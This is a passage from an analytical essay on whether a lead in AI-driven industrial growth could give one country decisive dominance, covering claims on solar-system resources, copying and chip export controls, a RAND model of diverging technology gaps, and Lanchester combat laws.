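His second argument does not require growth to accelerate. A country could use a temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all the Sun's energy. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an economy that captured all of it could be a billion times larger, if it had enough raw materials. That is 30 more doublings, compared with a little over eight from solar power on land.

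Davidson first considers what would happen if each country could claim only as much of the solar system as its share of world output. Suppose the United States has grown to 90 per cent of the world economy because it has the best technology. Eventually there is little left to invent, its growth slows, and the others catch up. But if it claims 90 per cent of the solar system while it is still ahead, its share no longer depends on its technology. William MacAskill makes the same point in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* and warns that a country or company could dominate the others this way without military action.

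Davidson leaves open whether a country could take more than its share, such as whether one with 60 per cent of world output could get over 90 per cent of the resources. The head-start arithmetic suggests that it could, even without any special advantage in space. If two parties expand at the same rate until all the sunlight is in use, they divide it in proportion to their sizes at that moment. A country with 60 per cent of world output that started about two and a half doublings before the rest would get 90 per cent. With a doubling time of three months, that head start would be less than eight months.

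Jordan Stone describes such a contest in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post. In his scenario, machines mine asteroids and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors power more mining, and their number grows until they form a Dyson swarm. Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, a range he later called a subjective opinion. Most of the work would come at the end. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 construction plan, the machines mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four of 31 years.

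Stone estimates that the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of this feedback, and 150 times after five. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, which any great power could afford. Stone worries more that making and launching so much equipment might take too long, because the first mover would keep growing in the meantime.

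Sharing the Sun could be harder than sharing the land on Earth, for two reasons. Anyone can build closer to the Sun and shade a rival's collectors, which would set off a race inwards until the equipment got too hot to work. A swarm of collectors would also be hard to detect at first, because they would be only millimetres thick and their owner could describe them as the power supply for an asteroid mine. Stone gives only about a 20 per cent chance that someone could manage this deception, and then only briefly.

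A reader of the post objected that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo and impossible to hide. Another reader argued that every party with self-copying machines would start at once, because none could risk waiting a year. In that case the first mover's lead would be small, and the contest in space would largely preserve the balance of power on Earth.

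Davidson commented that output on Earth might grow by so many orders of magnitude that the contest would be over before space mattered. Binder's figures for solar power on land allow growth of only about two and a half orders of magnitude. On Davidson's formula, a bloc that started with two-thirds of world output could reach 99 per cent within that range, but a bloc that started with 51 per cent would have to continue the contest in space to get there.

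### Who can get there, and what the law allows

The United States is much better placed than anyone else to begin expanding into space. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that SpaceX launches nearly 80 per cent of everything people send into space. Reusable rockets favour the largest operator, since each flight helps it launch faster and at lower cost. The researchers, Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi, compare SpaceX's position to the East India Company's control of sea trade. They think no American government has a strong incentive to restrain the company, because doing so would help China.

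In November 2026 Davidson discussed this lead with the physicist Avi Parrack. According to the episode's summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*, they considered whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out of space. The first-mover advantages they listed include scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failed attempts, better space robots and a stock of material that nobody has to launch from Earth. The stock of material could be the most durable advantage, because once a country's machines in space build most of their successors from asteroids, its rivals can no longer catch up by matching its rockets.

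Companies are already looking to space for energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground, which is the main argument for putting AI computers there. In an earlier 2026 interview for Forethought, Parrack said that such data centres depend on SpaceX's Starship cutting launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less. One reader gave this less than a 5 per cent chance of happening by 2032. If the reader is right, an industrial explosion that began around 2030 would be confined to Earth for its first years.

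The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (Article II, in the text published by UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office). Article I gives all states free access to every area of celestial bodies, so a country that shut its rivals out of the asteroid belt would break the treaty.

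But a country can use a resource without claiming to own the place it comes from. The Stimson Center notes that a 2015 US law gives American businesses the right to extract resources in space, and that several other governments have similar laws. According to ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law*, lawyers disagree about where permitted use ends and forbidden appropriation begins. The United States has responded by making agreements with partners through channels outside the United Nations, while China has concentrated on joint projects such as its lunar research station. Stone believes that building a Dyson swarm to seize power would be entirely legal today, and points out that NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the Sun. MacAskill, however, considers it unclear which private uses would violate the treaty.

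The history of satellites suggests that a formal right of free access does not produce equal shares. Phenomenal World (2026) traces the present dominance of private American companies in orbit to the Cold War, when the United States deployed satellites early and shaped the rules for orbits and radio frequencies. Without any annexation, most states have ended up with little influence over systems they rely on for communications and climate monitoring.

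### When growth slows down

As with molecular factories, a follower with the same physical limits as the leader catches up once the leader has been at those limits for as long as its head start. If A is two years ahead of B and both double their output every year, A produces four times as much as B until A reaches its maximum, and B catches up within two years after that.

On Earth, each country's maximum output depends partly on its territory. The United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land. By Binder's figures, covering all of it with solar panels would deliver around 370 terawatts, twenty times what the world uses now. If the rest of the world had not grown, the United States would account for about 95 per cent of the total. But if other countries later covered their own land with panels, its share would fall back to about 6 per cent. Nuclear power would make output less dependent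 on land, but the waste heat from so much of it would eventually warm the planet. So a country that wanted to stay far ahead would have to stop others from building on their own land, buy what they built or expand beyond its own territory.

This makes the rules for space more important than they might seem for such a distant prospect. MacAskill proposes in Forethought's essay that states delay the large-scale use of space resources or require international approval for it. The limits could be conditional, for example taking effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He estimates that an agreement not to seize these resources in the near term would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by about nine orders of magnitude. The leader would have the least reason to sign, because the agreement would also remove its best chance to make its lead permanent. He describes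 the current American position as very permissive towards private extraction.

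## Whether rivals catch up by copying

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's research by buying the leader's machines, hiring its engineers, reading its papers or stealing its designs. Copying lets the follower begin its own build-out sooner, and it may also let the follower grow faster than the leader afterwards.

### How earlier leads eroded

Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States while they were behind it, because they could adopt methods others had already worked out. According to the figures Forethought uses, income per person by 2022 had reached about nine-tenths of the American level in Japan and South Korea, and a little over a third in China. India could have copied the same methods, but its income per person was still less than a seventh of the American level, so being able to copy does not guarantee that a country will catch up.

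Catching up took these countries decades. An industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in one decade, so copying at the old pace would come far too late to help a rival. Whether a rival could catch up by copying therefore depends on whether copying would speed up along with growth.

Britain tried to prevent copying by law. An act of 1719 punished craftsmen who took their trades abroad, and from 1774 further acts banned the export of textile machinery. Parliament lifted the restrictions on craftsmen in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843, but both had failed long before then. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorised how the machines worked and sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island, nineteen years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill.

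The bans were hard to enforce because thousands of workers knew how the machines worked, and any of them could leave. An automated industry would have few such workers, but its designs would be in computer files, and one thief could copy them all at once.

The American lead in semiconductors eroded partly because American firms licensed their inventions to Japanese companies and later paid Taiwanese ones to make their chips. China, which cannot buy the best equipment, has found it much harder to catch up. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of memory for AI chips that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Owning large numbers of advanced American chips has not enabled Chinese firms to make equally good ones.

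### Factories in other countries

Much of the new industry could end up abroad without anyone copying the AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs German workers in existing German factories to build robots. An American company with a monopoly could charge enough to keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, most of the gains might go to the German factory owners. Either way, each generation of robots would build the next one in Germany.

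The American government could ban the sale of robots and AI services abroad, but American AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. If it allows these sales, rivals can take the robots apart and train their own AI on the answers that American AI gives to paying users.

Davidson wonders whether American firms could gradually buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy anything. The second possibility seems more important. A German factory run by American AI would stop working if the supplier switched the AI off. Germany could use the machines on its soil as leverage, but it would not have an independent industry until it also had AI good enough to run them.

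Davidson expects a lot of copying by default. Preventing it would mean excluding friendly democracies from trade, which many Americans would oppose. He can imagine two groups trying to prevent copying. One is a small group that has seized power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The other is an alliance of democracies that wants to outgrow authoritarian states. He regards the existing controls on chip exports as the alliance's first step.

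### How quickly AI methods spread

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Davidson notes that the announcement alone, with its graph of how performance rose with computing time, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used and improved on American training techniques.

Chinese developers have stayed close behind since then. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, and that people who say China is catching up often mistake its ambitions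 for achievements. Copying has kept the lag short but has not closed it. If AI progress has sped up, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in ability.

A lag of six and a half months would give the leader little advantage in an industrial contest. If both countries' industrial build-outs followed their AI progress by the same delay and output doubled every year, the leader's output would be less than one and a half times its rival's.

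This lag, however, depended on American supplies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their AI computing power by renting computers abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. Some also appear to use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot, denies that the gains in its latest flagship model came from distillation.

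### What export controls have achieved

The United States has begun to close these routes. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

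People familiar with the companies told reporters to expect long delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but it may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the measures against distillation will probably hurt developers before the limits on computing power do, since developers use other models' answers to refine interim releases. The limits on computing power matter more for the huge training runs behind flagship models.

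Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. On a widely used index of AI ability, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65, but a recent change in the index's method counted slightly against Chinese models. Most of this evidence is forecasts and anonymous reports from the first weeks of the new rule.

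Chinese companies also have ways to adapt. The largest ones have stockpiled American chips, and middlemen may be able to rent computers in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its latest model match others three or four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

If output doubled every year, a nine-month lag in copying would make the leader about 1.7 times as large as the follower, which is not enough for dominance. Chip controls might matter more later, because AI needs chips to run as well as to train. A country that stole the best model could still lack the computers to run it in a million factories.

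### Whether spies could keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in 2019 that leaks would matter less if AI brought changes like those of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a state thirty years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough at the faster pace. Technology projects often have leads of that length. Spying would not speed up as much, he thought, because spies would still have to get hired and win people's trust. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States.

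Commenters replied that a company that keeps its inventions to itself earns less than rivals that sell theirs. In an economy growing this fast, investors who could afford to support it one year might not be able to the next. One commenter suggested that the company could sell access to its inventions while keeping their workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. Paul Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

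In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, and its rivals learn 100 new ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up so much that everyone learns 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would have to keep 3,000 ideas secret. A lead therefore shrinks automatically if most progress happens outside the leading project. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research could probably gain a decisive advantage.

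A leader's advantage in industrial output depends on how long its lead is relative to the doubling time. If growth and copying both become ten times faster, the ratio between the leader's output and the follower's stays the same. That ratio grows only if copying speeds up less than growth does. For example, if output doubled every three months but a rival still needed a year to steal the designs and build its first factories, the leader's output would be 16 times as large by then.

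Another reader thought this likely, because leaks and espionage depend on social processes that AI would not speed up as much. Kokotajlo agreed that this difference makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

Rivals may be able to steal a model quickly. Kokotajlo has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe China has probably penetrated those companies already. A thief can copy a brilliant model's files as quickly as a mediocre one's. Building factories and getting people to use them takes longer.

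### How fast organisations can change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI methods, the products based on them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds, and that the economic effects would take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients will benefit sooner only if testing also speeds up.

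The need to reorganise firms and change regulations would slow the leader and give its rivals time to copy. It would slow the rivals too, since a country that stole a model would still have to reorganise its steel companies. The country that changed its firms and regulations fastest might then win the industrial contest without having the best AI. This argument is weaker for new factories than for hospitals, because a new factory without workers has few established practices to change, though its owners would still need land, permits and a power connection.

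### A model of the contest

Sytsma's RAND study puts these forces into one model of a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It follows three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much AI labour their economies use. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change as follows:

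dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ₃h + μy

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, copying closes the gap, which halves in about five years if λ is −0.14. When λ₁ is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it.

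The other terms link the gaps to one another. Using AI produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows the leader down (τ). The leader can spend part of its higher income on hardware (μ). The income gap, *y*, is the logarithm of the ratio of income per person. If investment responds to productivity at once, *y* equals *x* plus the smaller of *z* and *h*. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

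After the head start has faded, the gaps either close or widen. They can widen in three ways.

| Sytsma's name | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | λ₁ > 0 | The leader's AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it |
| Development flywheel | βρ > λ₁λ₂ | With enough hardware, wider use improves AI and better AI spreads further, faster than imitation closes the gaps |
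| Hardware moat | βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) | With hardware short, the leader spends its extra income on more of it and learns from using it, faster than rivals catch up |

The second and third conditions matter when λ₁ is negative, so that technology alone would converge. Suppose λ₁ is −0.15, λ₂ is −0.20 and ρ is 0.2. With enough hardware, the gaps widen if β is above 0.15. If hardware is short, with λ₃ at −0.25 and μ at 0.05, they widen only if β is above 0.6. A hardware shortage therefore makes it harder for a leader to widen its lead, but a leader that learns enough from use still can.

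### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. Each run simulated 20 years, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income ratio below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
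| 6 months | fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start hardly changes how many runs converge, because the parameters determine whether the gaps close or widen. The head start affects how far they have widened by year 20. In runs where the gaps widen but the ratio stays below 100, the leader's income is on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. These leads count as decisive in Sytsma's sense because they keep growing, though the leader would not usually be called dominant.

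Of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent have self-reinforcing technology. These runs typically take about ten years to get there, and the fastest take about three. Nearly all the others depend on the hardware moat and typically take about fourteen and a half years.

Sytsma then asked what a follower could still do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and ability to expand hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The next table shows the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevents within the 20 years.

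| Policy | Technology reinforces itself | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Acting earlier helps. If the follower applies strong denial well before the gap reaches fivefold, it prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involve self-reinforcing technology.

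### How much the model can tell us

The shares of runs are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λ₁. Sytsma draws λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value makes the gaps widen, so about 62 per cent of the runs are bound to diverge. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have given about 38 per cent.

Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ₁, 1,942 (about 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 per cent) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts Sytsma's other ranges but sees only a one in ten chance that λ₁ will be positive should put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent. An even chance would raise that to about 42 per cent.

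The upper limit of 0.50 depends partly on a guess about how much rivals copy. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year to the leader's rate. He also assumes that half of this gain would matter for the economy's technology, and that rivals would fail to copy a quarter of that half. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and then by a quarter gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If rivals failed to copy only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1. The model therefore cannot show whether rivals would copy fast enough, because it assumes how much they fail to copy.

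Current evidence on λ₁ is mixed. For almost two years, Chinese models have stayed about six months behind despite the large American advantage in computing power, so the gap had no strong tendency to widen while Chinese companies could rent American chips and learn from American models. Kapoor and colleagues report that in a test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. But AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it alone, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has begun. If so, the American lead should start to grow, although it will be hard to distinguish that growth from the effect of the chip controls.

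The results for denial also depend on how strong a policy Sytsma models. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so in most runs with self-reinforcing technology, λ₁ stays positive and the gaps keep widening, whatever else the policy does. A harsher policy might do better. The figure of 92.8 per cent for the other runs is based on only about 80 cases.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. Full-stack denial resembles the American chip controls, but the United States uses those against a country that is behind. China could not deny advanced chips to the country that designs them, but it could withhold motors and gearboxes from American robot makers if they still depended on Chinese suppliers by then.

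The model probably exaggerates the gaps in two ways. First, it lets a gap widen forever, with no limit from land, energy or materials. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap could end up very large but finite. Second, the model measures income per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American lead of 100 to one in income per person would be about 25 to one in total output.

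The model has two separate economies that make a single good, and it represents copying only as a number that narrows the gaps between them. In the model, the leader cannot sell AI to the follower's factories, although Davidson expects much of the new industry to spread that way. The leader also cannot lose a supplier it needs. Selling AI abroad might close the deployment gap quickly, or it might make the follower so dependent that it never develops its own AI.

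Sytsma's model also leaves out third countries, alliances and military power, so a follower that falls behind cannot pool its industry with others or attack. Real governments could do both, and the model's results give them a reason to act before the gap reaches fivefold.

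## How output becomes military power

A's steel, solar panels and robot factories give it military power only if it devotes part of its output to weapons, moves them to where the fighting is and uses them well. Economists usually model this in two steps, as Skaperdas (2011) describes. Economic inputs produce military capacity, and the two sides' capacities then determine each side's chance of winning.

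### From factories to forces

Suppose A produces four times as much as B and spends 5 per cent of its output on arms. B can match this by spending 20 per cent. If A's lead grows to ten to one, B has to spend half its output, and beyond twenty to one B could not match A's arms spending even with its entire output.

Matching A would also slow B's growth, because missiles, unlike machine tools, can't make more machine tools. The one-good economy grows at 0.76 a year when it reinvests everything. If half of what it could reinvest goes into weapons instead, it grows at about 0.35 a year, and after two years it is less than half the size it would otherwise have been. A faces the same choice. It would end up with the largest arsenal if it built factories first and weapons later, but its rivals could attack while it was still lightly armed.

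A country's total economic output is a poor guide to how many weapons of a particular kind it can make. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) notes that Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is buying 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times as large. American arms makers specialise in small numbers of expensive weapons, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby drone market, from which cheap military drones developed. The United States has moved faster when its leaders insisted. After the defence secretary made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half.

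General-purpose robots would make switching easier, since the same machines could assemble lorries one week and drones the next, given the designs. Explosives and rocket motors would still need their own plants, which A would have to build in advance.

Automation would help most with replacing losses. Scharre reports that the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors in 39 days of fighting against Iran in 2026, and that it will need years to replace them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring smaller military gains than many people assume, partly because firepower between equals is so heavy that no weapon survives for long. An army that relied on AGI would need constant resupply, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. This is a good argument against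 expecting much from clever software alone, but also a reason to worry about a country whose factories can replace a lost drone fleet in a week.

Automation would also remove the need for crews, so a country could have more fighting machines than people of military age, and no crew members would die when the machines were destroyed. Pilotless aircraft need no ejection seats or training flights, and a country can store them for years, as it does missiles.

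Distance would remain a problem. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a country can apply less strength the further it sends its forces, and that bases near the enemy reduce the loss. But the enemy can attack those bases. Iranian missiles destroyed an American early-warning aircraft in the Gulf and hit five refuelling planes. Robots would still need fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so much of a large force would have to carry supplies instead of fighting.

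### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote down equations for how numbers and quality combine in battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let each red unit destroy *r* green units per hour and each green unit *g* red ones. If every unit can aim at any enemy, then

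dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, and the stronger side wins. If 1,000 units fight 500 equally effective ones to the end, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays at 1,000² − 500² = 750,000, so the larger side has √750,000, or about 866, units left. It loses about 134 units and destroys 500. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy must destroy. A side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to draw.

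The linear law describes artillery that fires into an area without aiming. The number of hits then also depends on how many targets are in the area:

dR/dt = −gGR

dG/dt = −rRG

Now rR − gG stays constant, so each side's fighting strength is proportional to its numbers. Lanchester thought hand-to-hand combat also followed a linear law, since a soldier with a sword can fight only the opponent in front of him.

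| Numerical advantage | Larger side's survivors, square law | Larger side's survivors, linear law | Quality the smaller side needs for a draw, square law | The same, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 87% | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 to 1 | 94% | 67% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 4 to 1 | 97% | 75% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10 to 1 | 99.5% | 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

RAND researchers used the square law in a January report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 in 1945, and they suspect that no side can get a much larger advantage in lethality against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, a country with more than three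 times its rival's numbers would win any battle that follows the square law. In their example, 950 cheap drones beat 300 fighters that are nine times as good. By the square law, about 300 of the drones would survive.

The researchers also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. A force with three robots for every J-20 would therefore cost about two-thirds as much as the crewed force, and could fight it to a draw even if each J-20 were nine times as good as each robot. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more than its opponent.

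The square law fails when one side cannot use all its units at once. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's are three times as effective. Red wins if all the units fight at once, but if green can fight the two halves of red's force one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left. In general, splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. So if A has four times as many identical drones as B but must send them across an ocean in sixteen equal waves, B can hold A to a draw.

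Hiding also weakens the larger side. Defenders who spread out under cover force the attacker to fire without aiming, which brings the battle closer to the linear law. MacKay adds that a small force with far better weapons may do well against a much larger one, because it can easily find targets while most of its enemies cannot get a shot at it.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from the American battle for the small island of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis in which the square law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.99) and the linear law accounts for 90 per cent. The battle therefore hardly distinguishes between the two laws.

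Larger battles fit much worse. For the tank battle of Kursk in 1943, *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports an earlier study in which the linear law had an R² of 0.62 and the square law 0.29. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that no basic Lanchester law fitted either battle well or consistently did better than the others. MacKay finds this unsurprising, because the constant slaughter that the equations describe leaves few good records, and battles with good records tend to consist of many small engagements.

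Pincombe and colleagues found that a side's daily losses at Kursk rose with its own numbers and had little relation to the enemy's. Commanders may have sent the most troops to where they expected the heaviest losses, but the researchers doubt that this explains the pattern. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired did not depend on how many soldiers they had in action. When the researchers multiplied that amount by the number of Soviet troops, the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses.

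At Kursk, an army's ammunition supply predicted the damage it did better than its number of soldiers did. One battle cannot establish a rule, but this finding is more favorable to a country with automated factories than either law is, because factories make ammunition.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins. Economists prefer contest success functions, which turn each side's effort into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds. In the ratio form, side 1's chance is

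p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the resources each side commits, and *m* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If A commits four times as much as B, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when *m* is 3. As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations.

In the difference form, the chance depends on how much more one side commits:

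p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Hirshleifer thinks this form suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, because a side that commits nothing still keeps something.

The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters even if the ratio of forces stays constant. Suppose A commits twice as much as B and both double their forces every year. In the ratio form, A's chance of winning never changes. In the difference form with *k* at 0.02, it rises from 73 per cent, when the forces are 100 and 50, to 98 per cent two years later, when they are 400 and 200. Growth alone would then make A dominant. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, notes that economists do not agree on which form is more realistic, and nobody can have tested either on economies that double every year.

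Both forms take each side's commitment as given, but a poor country can choose to commit a larger share of its resources. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders have good reason to invest relatively more in fighting, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. They lose less than a rich side would by taking resources out of production, and they can gain a share of what the rich side produces.

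A simple version of the model shows how strong this effect can be. A has four units of resources and B has one. Each divides its resources between production and arms, and the two then split their combined product according to the ratio form. When *m* is 1, B puts everything into arms and A puts in about 31 per cent. A ends up with only 55 per cent of the product, despite starting with 80 per cent of the resources. A's share exceeds 80 per cent only once *m* rises slightly above 3, which agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

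The paradox offers B less protection as the gap grows, because B cannot put more into arms than it has. If A starts with 256 times B's resources and *m* is still 1, A gets 94 per cent of the product and devotes less than 6 per cent of its resources to arms. The model also assumes that B would rather devote its resources to arms than give in. Governments are more willing to do that when they are fighting for survival than over trade terms.

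### Skill and concealment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the results of modern wars depend heavily on force employment, the doctrine and tactics an army uses. As Hwang summarises it, Biddle holds that superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant. Biddle was arguing against theories that explain victory by who has the better weapons. The Dupuy Institute says the use of Lanchester's equations is rooted in that way of thinking.

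Weisiger describes the tactics that decide battles. An army that masses its forces under heavy fire risks losing them, so a competent defender spreads out under cover, combines different kinds of weapon and gives up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but the losses would still be heavy. It could also find the best available gamble, such as Germany's advance through the Ardennes in 1940, but it could not remove the risk. Opponents can make themselves unpredictable and look for the blind spots of a new system.

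The RAND researchers reach a similar conclusion about hiding. According to ScienceBlog, they expect AI to manage swarms of decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to the gaps between satellites. They point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly. This is weak evidence, because a rough answer is often good enough to aim a missile, and a country with automated factories could build many more sensors. Their simpler point, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, is more convincing. They also expect local units to keep making many of their own decisions, because those units know things that headquarters does not.

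Biddle's theory describes armies of people, who need years to learn difficult tactics. In an automated army, skill would consist largely of software. Once one drone squadron had learned to use cover well, its owner could copy that skill to every other squadron the same day. That would remove much of the skill gap between armies with equally good AI, and numbers would matter more. If B had worse AI, it might lose its advantage in skill as well as in numbers. A thief who copied A's software could also copy its tactics.

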